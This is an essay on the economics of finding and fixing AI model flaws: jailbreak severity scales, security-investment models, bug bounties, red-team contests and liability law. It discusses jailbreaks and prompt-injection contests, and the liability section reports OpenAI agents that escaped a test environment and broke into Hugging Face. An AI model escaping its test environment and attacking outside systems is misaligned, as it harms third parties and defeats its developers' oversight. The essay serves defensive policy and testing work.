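The administration was more worried about who might use the model. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use it. Such attackers belong to the top two levels of RAND's scale. An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos. Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of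 a "lack of seriousness" and said the directive would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as an isolated case.

Amazon has never publicly explained why it considered the finding urgent. A spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Anthropic asked what this jailbreak had unlocked, while the government asked what a better one could unlock. The government's question is reasonable because a small bypass can be a sign that larger ones exist, and a developer may not get a second warning.

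The Amazon report was weak evidence for that fear, though. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. Its system card, public since June 9, already reported that the UK AI Security Institute had got Fable 5 to answer questions about attacking software and to carry out some steps of an attack. That was more worrying than Amazon's result, in which researchers got the model to repair code. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the finding, but it is less clear that the company handled its government's alarm well.

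Some also objected to how the directive used the law. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo said the directive appeared to be a significant new application of export controls, with consequences for the wider AI industry. One person told Axios that it was effectively a licensing regime.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained its new classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to argue that the old ones were inadequate. Anthropic later relaxed the disputed rule by designing the next version, Fable 5.1, to allow some of the searches for source code flaws that Fable 5 had blocked.

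### Rating a jailbreak by what it opens

During the suspension, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum took up in November. The scale runs from CJS-0 (merely informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

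A reviewer sets a jailbreak's level by adding up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. But if the jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the reviewer stops scoring and assigns CJS-0, even if it is broad, easy to use or easy to discover. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound, the Amazon finding would get CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

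Reviewers can raise a rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't fix the weakness quickly. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one someone is already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

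An obvious weakness of the scale is that Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same thing, and a jailbreak's rating can fall to zero on those grounds. A developer that rates its own jailbreaks has a reason to choose a generous list of existing tools, so the rating is more credible if someone else chooses the list. The scale also does not address the government's concern about what might come next, because it rates a jailbreak that someone has found, not the chance that a worse one exists.

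The maxim is wrong to assume that any hole will do. The attackers in the November 2025 espionage case needed Claude to carry out long stretches of real intrusions, so a bypass that only got code repaired would have been useless to them. Yet that same bypass was enough to leave every Anthropic customer without the company's best model for nearly three weeks. A hole that is worth nothing to an attacker can still be very expensive for a developer if the people deciding how to respond treat all holes alike.

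## How much a developer should spend on finding and fixing flaws

Because a flaw can cost a developer far more than it is worth to an attacker, the developer has to base its testing budget on its own potential losses and how much each extra dollar would reduce them. Economists had a standard method for this calculation long before language models existed.

### Spending against a fixed threat

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) examines how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The information's vulnerability, p, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on protection. The loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. The breach function, S(z), is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company spends z more dollars. It starts at p and falls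 as z rises, but each dollar reduces it by less than the one before.

With no extra spending the company expects to lose pL. Spending z cuts that to S(z)L, so the net benefit is [p − S(z)]L − z. This is largest where

−S′(z)L = 1

S′(z) is the change in the chance of a breach per extra dollar. The company should keep spending until an extra dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. If the first dollar prevents less than that, it should spend nothing.

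The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S. In one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb study, each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so S(z) = p × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective spending is. The best amount is then ln(kpL)/k. As a share of the expected loss pL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kpL, and it peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when x = e.

At that peak, a company with an expected loss of $1 million would spend $368,000 and still expect to lose the same amount. If spending works better, the company needs less of it. At x = 10, it would spend $230,000 and expect to lose $100,000. At x = 1 or below, any spending would cost more than it saved.

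Gordon and Loeb prove the 37% limit for their other family of functions too, though the best amount to spend is often well below it. They also find that the most vulnerable assets are not always the ones to protect. In one of their examples, with a loss of $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it each dollar removes too little of the risk. An open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can strip out would probably fall above that range.

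The 37% limit does not hold for every reasonable breach function, a question left open in 2002. Willemson writes in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, but that these dropped some of the original assumptions, including the one that each dollar achieves less than the last. Willemson kept the assumptions and still found cases where the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then relaxed one technical condition, on how smoothly the breach function bends, and found cases where the best amount is arbitrarily close to 100%.

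Willemson's curves describe a risk that a company can eliminate or nearly eliminate for a fixed sum. If each dollar removes almost as much risk as the last until none is left, it makes sense to remove all of it, even when that costs nearly as much as the expected loss. Some repairs to language models may be like this. A new classifier that closes a whole patch region is worth little until it is finished, and Gordon and Loeb's limit assumes that security spending has no such fixed costs. A developer should therefore not treat 37% as a ceiling on its testing budget without knowing how its own risk falls as spending rises, and nobody has measured that for a language model.

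Two other assumptions matter more for AI. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack constant, so in their model better security never deters attackers. They also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, because a decision-maker facing ruin would not simply weigh average losses against costs.

### A race between attacker and defender

Majumdar and Chavan bring in an attacker who responds to the defence. Besides their proofs about when repeated repair eventually closes every hole, they describe a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. The defender goes first and buys two things:

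- **A discovery rate, m:** how fast the defender finds and removes a flaw before anyone exploits it.
- **A repair rate, u:** how fast the defender closes the flaw once an attacker has exploited it.

The attacker then picks an amount of effort, a. Each unit of effort costs c, which the attacker commits in advance, and adds r to the attacker's rate of finding the flaw. If the defender finds the flaw first, the race ends without harm. Otherwise the attacker gains v per day until the repair, which takes 1/u days on average.

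The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), so the expected profit is

(v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so if the first sliver of effort does not pay, no larger amount will. When a is close to zero, a unit of effort adds about r/m to the chance of winning, and winning is worth v/u. The attacker therefore stays away if vr/(mu) is no more than c, which rearranges to

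m × u ≥ vr/c

The defender must find or fix flaws faster when an attack gains more per day or the attacker's search works better, but can be slower when the attacker's effort costs more. Because the rates of finding and fixing flaws multiply, a defender who finds flaws slowly can compensate by fixing them quickly.

Suppose the attacker gains $1,000 a day, a unit of effort costs $500 and r is 0.02, so one unit would find the flaw in 50 days on average. Then vr/c is 0.04. The defender's discovery rate is 0.1 per day and the repair rate is 0.2, so the defender takes ten days on average to find the flaw and five to close it after an attack. The product of these two rates is 0.02, which is less than 0.04, so attacking pays.

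The attacker's optimal effort satisfies ra + m = √(vrm/(cu)), which here is about 0.141. The attacker therefore spends about $1,036 on 2.07 units of effort and has a 29% chance of winning the race. Each success lasts five days, so the defender should expect about 1.5 days of compromise. The attacker should expect a profit of about $430.

The defender could remove the attacker's reason to try by finding flaws in five days instead of ten, or by repairing them in two and a half days instead of five. Either change doubles one of the two rates and brings their product to 0.04.

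Attack attempts can increase even as the defence improves. In this example, if the discovery rate rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the attacker would respond by increasing effort from about 1.7 units to 2.5, but the chance of a compromise would fall from 78% to 50%. More attacks in a developer's logs after a round of testing therefore don't necessarily mean that the testing failed.

### When deterrence is worth buying

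Whether the defender should pay for deterrence depends on how much it costs to raise the discovery rate. Suppose each day of compromise costs the defender $10,000 and the repair rate stays at 0.2. With no extra spending, the expected loss is $14,645.

| Price of raising m by 0.1 | Best m | Chance of compromise | Extra spending | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.2 | none | $10,000 | none |
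| $15,000 | 0.139 | 17% | $5,833 | $8,333 |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 29% | none | $14,645 |

The defender should buy full deterrence at prices up to $12,500. Between $12,500 and about $17,700, it should buy some extra discovery and accept that attacks will continue. Above that, it should buy nothing.

Full deterrence saves $14,645, but it is the defender's best option only up to a price of $12,500. At $13,500, it would still beat doing nothing, but the last part of the improvement would cost more than the loss it prevents, so the defender does slightly better by stopping at a discovery rate of about 0.17 and accepting a 7% chance of compromise.

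These prices cover a single race over a single flaw, so they are not annual budgets. Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples also use invented values, and nobody has fitted the model to a real developer. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a rough idea of what an attacker pays to search for a flaw, but a developer would also need to know how much a day of access is worth to the attacker and how much it would cost everyone else.

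Paying for both faster discovery and faster repair is often cheaper than paying for only one. Suppose doubling either rate costs $10,000 and smaller increases cost proportionally less. The defender could then deter the attacker by raising both rates by 41%, for about $8,300, instead of doubling one. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, having the option to speed up repair cuts the cost of deterrence by about a quarter.

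Cheaper attacks change the balance between discovery and repair. If the attacker's effort cost $50 a unit instead of $500, m × u would have to reach 0.4, twenty times its starting value. The most a defender should pay for deterrence through discovery would fall from $12,500 to $1,250 for each 0.1. The defender would therefore need far more protection but have less reason to buy all of it. In Majumdar and Chavan's examples, when attacks are cheapest, the best plan spends extra only on repair. This plan cuts the expected time under compromise by more than 60% and the defender's total cost by more than a third, compared with a defender who can buy only discovery.

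### What the attacker knows and how the attacker pays

In the game, the attacker can see the defence. Outsiders can test a model's safeguards, but they can't easily see how quickly its developer finds or repairs flaws. If the defender in the example secretly doubles its discovery rate, the attacker still puts in 2.07 units of effort, wins 17% of the time and loses about $180 on average. The defender's expected loss falls to about $8,600, but it would have fallen to zero if the improvement had been publicly known.

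A developer therefore has a reason to publish credible evidence about its testing and repair times, as long as the details don't help attackers. Buyers need this evidence too. Anderson and Moore compare software to used cars, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for quality, so sellers have little reason to provide it. A developer's own claim that its safeguards are strong is unlikely to impress attackers or buyers much.

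The timing of the attacker's costs matters more than it first appears. In the game, the attacker commits the whole budget before the search begins. Someone who pays by the day and stops as soon as either side finds the flaw would have an expected profit of

a × (vr/u − c)/(ra + m)

where c is now the daily cost of a unit of effort. The discovery rate m appears only in the denominator. Raising it makes the profit smaller but can never turn it into a loss, because a shorter race also costs the attacker less. With the example's other numbers, attacking pays whenever a unit of effort costs less than $100 a day, however fast the defender finds flaws. Only faster repair can change that.

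Real attackers probably fall in between. They pay for queries as they go, but they build their tools in advance and may keep searching for some time after the developer closes the flaw. The conclusion that better testing deters attackers depends heavily on an assumption about when they pay, so developers would be unwise to rely on it without evidence.

Majumdar and Chavan's attacker and defender also compete to find only one flaw. If a model has ten equally hard-to-find flaws, and the same search could turn up any of them, a small effort is about ten times as likely to find at least one. Deterrence then requires m × u to be ten times as high. The number of flaws strongly affects whether an attacker thinks the search is worth starting, though it has little effect on how long a defender takes to fix them all. Broad repairs help deter attackers because they reduce the number of separate flaws.

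Assuming a single flaw also leaves out a reason to vary the testing. In the game, automated testing and human red-teaming are interchangeable, so the defender buys whichever raises the discovery rate at lower cost. When a system has many flaws, a cheap method that keeps missing the same family of attacks can't replace an expensive one that finds it.

### Attackers who ignore the price

For an intelligence service with millions of dollars for one operation, $1,036 of effort is negligible. An attacker who doesn't care about cost effectively has a c of zero, so no finite value of m × u will deter them. The defender can still make a compromise less likely or shorter.

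Suppose such an attacker puts in 50 units of effort, worth $25,000, whatever the defender does. The attacker's discovery rate is then 1 per day, ten times the defender's.

| Defence | Chance of compromise | Expected days of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 91% | 4.5 |
| Discovery rate doubled | 83% | 4.2 |
| Repair rate doubled | 91% | 2.3 |

Doubling the discovery rate barely helps, because the attacker still finds flaws five times as fast. To get the chance of compromise back down to 29%, the defender would need to find flaws 24 times as fast as before. Doubling the repair rate halves the damage, so repair is usually the better investment against a well-funded attacker.

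That advice fails if the harm is complete at the first success. An attacker who steals a secret, or gets the one missing step for a weapon, loses nothing when the developer closes the hole the next day. If such a success is worth a lump sum G to the attacker, the expected profit is G × ra/(ra + m) − ca, and deterrence requires

m ≥ Gr/c

The required discovery rate no longer depends on the repair rate, so faster repair cannot make up for slower discovery. With the earlier values of r and c, a success worth $5,000 still requires a discovery rate of 0.2 per day. A success worth $1 million requires a rate of 40 per day, which means finding and removing the flaw within 36 minutes on average. No testing team works that fast, so the developer has to make the attacker's search harder by adding independent layers or leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

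Few misuses of a language model need only one answer. A long project needs many, so fixing a jailbreak after the third answer may still stop the work, and it also keeps other people from copying the method. The fix loses value only to the extent that the attacker already has what the project needs. The worst case for a developer is a trained, well-funded attacker who needs one answer, because neither the cost of finding a jailbreak nor a quick fix offers much protection.

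### Who bears the loss

All these calculations use the defender's own loss. When an attacker uses a model against someone else, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's budget.

Suppose the $10,000 a day in the worked example is the total harm, and the developer bears a tenth of it. The most the developer would pay for full deterrence then drops from $12,500 to $1,250, and if full deterrence costs more than about $1,770, it would buy no extra discovery. At a price of $10,000, the developer and everyone else together would be better off with full deterrence, but the developer does best by spending nothing, which leaves others with an expected loss of about $13,200.

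Anderson drew attention to this problem in 2001 with evidence from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

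Anderson and Moore call this moral hazard. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they stopped taking care. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks surely differed in other ways, so it can't show how much of the fraud the liability rules caused. But it shows that the size of a security budget is a poor measure of protection, since the banks that spent more also lost more.

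Users, like banks, have little incentive to prevent losses that fall on others. Anderson cites Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer from attack but hardly $1 to stop others from using it to attack Amazon. Anderson and Moore conclude that the law should put liability on whoever can best manage the risk. For a model's safeguards, that is usually the developer, because only the developer can retrain the model and see all its traffic. For an agent's permissions, it may be the company that deployed the agent.

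American law is only starting to settle this for AI. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case concerns harm to an outsider from the developer's own testing, which both economic models leave out.

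California's suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, too little to change the budget of a company that size. The court might count differently, and the suit's other demands could cost far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. The suit also seeks to make the company install monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after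 that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", based partly on OpenAI's own warnings and incident reports. Using such documents as evidence could discourage developers from testing. If a developer's liability depends on what it knew, every flaw its testers record is possible evidence against it, and a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself.

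Strict liability avoids it differently, because the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes this rule for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary warns, almost exactly as Anderson does, that society otherwise pays for companies' decisions.

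The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on November 19, relies more on regulation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could pass stronger rules. Jacobs complains that AI developers are left to regulate themselves even though their models have escaped from tests and hacked outside firms. Her complaint fits the Hugging Face incident better than it fits cases where a jailbroken model advises a criminal who then does the harm, which most safeguards exist to prevent.

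Even strict liability can't make a developer pay more than everything it owns. If a catastrophe would cost a hundred times what the company is worth, the company would bear at most 1% of the loss, so it will spend too little on finding and fixing flaws. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable for its software's flaws, because a single flaw can affect many customers at once. A universal jailbreak can do the same. For harms this large, the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to test, which is an argument for requiring testing before release.

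## Bug bounties, contests and hired testers

There are three ways a developer can pay outsiders to test its model. In a bug bounty, it pays for each qualifying flaw. In a contest, it pays the people who finish first or score highest. When it hires a red team or orders a penetration test, it pays for the testers' time, whatever they find. The choice affects who loses money when nobody finds a flaw, and how much the developer can conclude from that result.

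### Paying for flaws, for rank or for time

Suppose an expert who charges $200 an hour would need 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. A developer that hires the expert for 500 hours pays $100,000 and, if the search is random, has a 37% chance of getting nothing. Under a bounty, the developer owes nothing until somebody succeeds, so the testers bear that risk. They would need $100,000 per success to break even over many searches, but many accept much less. Participants in the 4,720-hour test of Anthropic's classifier prototype earned an average of about $20 an hour, presumably because some wanted the credit or enjoyed the work.

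When a bounty brings in no reports, the developer may not know whether fifty experts failed or nobody tried. Hired testers can record their hours and the attacks they try. If a team finds no flaw in 800 hours, the developer can be 95% confident that similar testers would need more than about 267 hours per flaw on average. A bounty can provide nearly as much information if the developer can observe the testing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants a free test version of its latest model and classifiers, so the company should be able to count failed attempts that nobody reports. The developer still has to check which model the testers attacked, since most of the 1,000 hours of bounty testing before Fable 5's launch targeted a different one.

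Bounty testers earn the most by going after flaws they can find and prove quickly. They have little reason to write up failures or to explore variations on an attack that already works. In its separate bounty for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. This sensibly avoids paying repeatedly for one patch region, but it leaves the developer to work out how large the region is.

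Most people who enter a contest also go unpaid, but the organiser knows how many took part and what they tried. Contestants who fall far behind have a reason to stop, and the leaders have a reason to hide their methods until the end. Hired testers can spend weeks on a difficult attack that may fail, which few people would do for a small bounty. However, they earn as much for an unproductive week as for a productive one, and they usually want the client to hire them again.

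### What an unclaimed reward can prove

In the early 2000s the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure security. A developer offers money for a flaw and raises the offer until someone takes it. While a $50,000 offer is unclaimed, finding a flaw presumably costs more than $50,000, because otherwise someone would find one at a profit. The developer gets a minimum estimate of the cost of breaking its product, based on the behavior of people who might break it.

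The reasoning can be written as an inequality. A tester who values an hour at w dollars, expects to search for H hours and has a chance q of getting paid for a valid find should search if

q × R > w × H

where R is the reward. If nobody claims the reward, H is probably more than qR/w for everyone able to try. With a $50,000 reward, time worth $200 an hour and certain payment, the search must take more than 250 hours. If there is an even chance that a rival reports first or the developer rejects the report, 125 hours is enough to put testers off, and the minimum cost falls to $25,000. At $20 an hour with certain payment, the same $50,000 would justify 2,500 hours. An unclaimed reward therefore says more about dollars than about hours, and an attacker who enjoys the work may count the hours as free.

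A reward that rises over time gives researchers a reason to delay reporting flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a reward that grows steadily, R(t) = R₀ + εt, where R₀ is the starting amount and ε is the daily increase. A researcher who has already found a flaw gains ε by waiting another day, but loses the whole reward if somebody else reports it first. If that happens with probability d per day, the researcher does better by waiting until the reward reaches ε/d. For a reward that starts at $10,000 and rises by $100 a day, with a 0.5% daily chance of a rival report, that means waiting until it reaches $20,000 on day 100, while the flaw stays open. A fixed reward removes the reason to wait, but it shows the developer only whether the cost of finding a flaw is above or below that amount.

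An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence of a minimum cost when few people compete for it. Suppose five people could each find a flaw for less than $50,000, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of hearing about the programme, applying and getting in. There is then a 33% chance that none of them takes part and the reward stays unclaimed.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) make this worse by taking away public credit. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of software bounties, finds that a company's optimal cash reward for a severe flaw falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar's worth of recognition. By the same rule, a company whose NDA deprives researchers of $10,000 worth of recognition should offer $5,000 more. An NDA may also stop outsiders from learning whether anyone has claimed the reward, in which case the reward can't serve as public evidence of anything.

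Larger rewards may not attract much more effort. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites Sridhar and Ng's analysis of more than 3,800 months of bounty programmes on HackerOne, which found that researchers respond only weakly to higher rewards. Sridhar and Ng infer that most researchers work mainly for reasons other than money. If so, doubling a reward might attract few new testers, and an unclaimed $50,000 would be only slightly better evidence than an unclaimed $25,000. More testers don't always help either. According to the same review, when many people joined bounty platforms during the COVID-19 pandemic, valid but duplicate reports rose disproportionately, which lowered the average reward for good work.

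A finder might also get more money elsewhere. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that bug bounties paid about as much as a Russian underground market for exploits, or less. That comparison is nine years old and concerns software, so it may not hold for jailbreaks. A seller can hardly prove that a jailbreak works without revealing it, and the developer may block it soon after the buyer starts using it. Still, if a criminal would pay $200,000 for a jailbreak, a $50,000 reward will attract only finders who refuse to sell to criminals, and the reward can stay unclaimed while someone else uses the flaw.

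A higher reward also doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has become more confident. In the *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* model, the best reward for severe flaws falls as testing removes them and rises with the likelihood that some remain. The paper recommends setting rewards by what a breach would cost the company and what an exploit is worth to attackers. Under Schechter's scheme, a developer raises the reward because nobody has claimed it. An outsider who sees only the new figure can't tell which reason applies.

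### What AI developers pay for

AI companies were slow to pay for jailbreaks. When OpenAI opened a bounty of up to $20,000 in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025, and its current programme pays up to $35,000.

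OpenAI still separates flaws it can fix one at a time from those it can't. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public on March 25, covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways around its account controls (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and the researcher can identify separate steps that would fix them. Quinn reports a top reward of $7,500.

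OpenAI's bounty covers prompt injection, which has no known general fix, only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule makes reports easy to check. If an attack works 50% of the time, OpenAI's staff have a 94% chance of seeing it succeed within four tries. For an attack that works 10% of the time, they would need 27 tries to have the same chance. The bounty doesn't reward anyone for reporting the weaker attack, but an attacker could still profit from it. If 1,000 people's agents read a web page containing an injection that works 10% of the time, it would hijack 100 of them on average.

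OpenAI runs private programmes for biology. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten test questions answered with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) offered the same $25,000 for a test with five questions. Both were closer to contests than to bounties, since only the first success earned the full amount.

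In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign an NDA. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether a second successful jailbreak would earn the same amount. So even if nobody has claimed the $50,000, that doesn't show that breaking the model's biology safeguards costs that much. The reward would be better evidence of the cost if OpenAI published how many people it had accepted, how many hours they had spent and whether anyone had won.

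Anthropic's programme has similar restrictions, but it pays for each new universal jailbreak. Participants receive a set of harmful questions about biological threats, and the company uses a private rubric to scale the reward by how detailed and accurate the answers are. In July 2026 it opened a channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA, but it pays nothing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out.

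Flaws in ordinary software can earn far more. In November 2026, OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can raise the $100,000 to $171,925, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a new feature, by 1.15 for a high-quality report and by another 1.15 for researchers in the top loyalty tier.

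| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, ways around account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (November 2026) | Software flaws | $172,000 | The public |
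| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks for biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 channel (July 2026) | Jailbreaks for hacking | Nothing | Anyone, with no NDA |

These amounts don't reliably reflect how much harm each flaw could do. In an example from OpenAI, a flaw that allows a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account would earn $51,577 with bonuses, up from $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. That is slightly more than the reward for a jailbreak that works on every question in the company's biology test. Before the increase, researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, though the flaw was presumably no less dangerous then. Rewards also depend on how easily the company can use a finding and how many people can supply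 it.

### What contests measure

Anthropic ran an eight-day contest in February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model.

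Four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was nearly universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than the two prizes it had advertised. That is about $162 per contest participant, or 18 cents per chat. In Anthropic's earlier bounty on the prototype, participants found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. The two tests used different questions and different versions of the classifiers, so the contest format may not have caused the difference.

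Contests are especially useful for comparing models because many people attack them under the same rules, but participants may prefer the models they expect to break easily. In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers therefore hid the names of the 13 models and varied their order, so that each participant started on an effectively random one. Gray Swan hosted the contest on its Arena, a platform where people compete for money by attacking AI systems. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of the submissions but 3.2% of the chats, so anyone comparing contests has to check which rate was reported for each.

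A count of successful attacks also doesn't show how many separate flaws there are. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a contestant could change one word and submit the same attack as a new one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Arena contest that offered money for getting agents to write malicious code, spread misinformation or disclose private data, among other things. Beaumont (2025) writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the UK AI Security Institute's work with Gray Swan on attacking agents identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. If each repair closed 1,000 of them, as in the best case in the earlier table on patch regions, 62 repairs would be enough, but developers would have little hope of keeping up if every vulnerability needed its own repair.

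In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a prompt injection contest that offered $300,000 in prizes. At $200 an hour, that money would hire one expert for 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Reflection also entered its own model, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the contest as the largest and most realistic of its kind so far. The sponsors had an interest in finding flaws, but some were also paying for a test whose results they could use to promote their models.

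Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the first Arena contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually break the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker must plant text or images where the agent will find them. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thinks that number would be falling if the company had not worked to keep them interested. If able testers are becoming scarcer, a clean contest result in 2026 may reflect fewer good attempts as well as better safeguards. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates in response, and Fredrikson thinks a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of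 experience.

### Hired testers and who pays them

The main reason to hire testers is that a developer can give them access it would never give the public. Gray Swan runs private contests in which vetted participants under NDA sometimes attack models without safeguards, and Anthropic has shown government testers its classifiers' scores while they worked. According to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, OpenAI hired the security company SpecterOps in 2025 to continuously simulate attacks on its corporate network, cloud systems and live products. In November 2026 it also brought in Cathedral Systems, whose researchers work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses.

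The access a company gives hired testers makes each hour of testing more productive and lets them examine defences that outsiders can't see. It also makes them dependent on the company whose product they are judging, because the company can withdraw the access or hire somebody else next time.

In 2001, Anderson described what can go wrong, starting from the used-car comparison mentioned earlier. If 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000, buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the price falls to $1,000. The usual remedy for security products is an independent evaluation.

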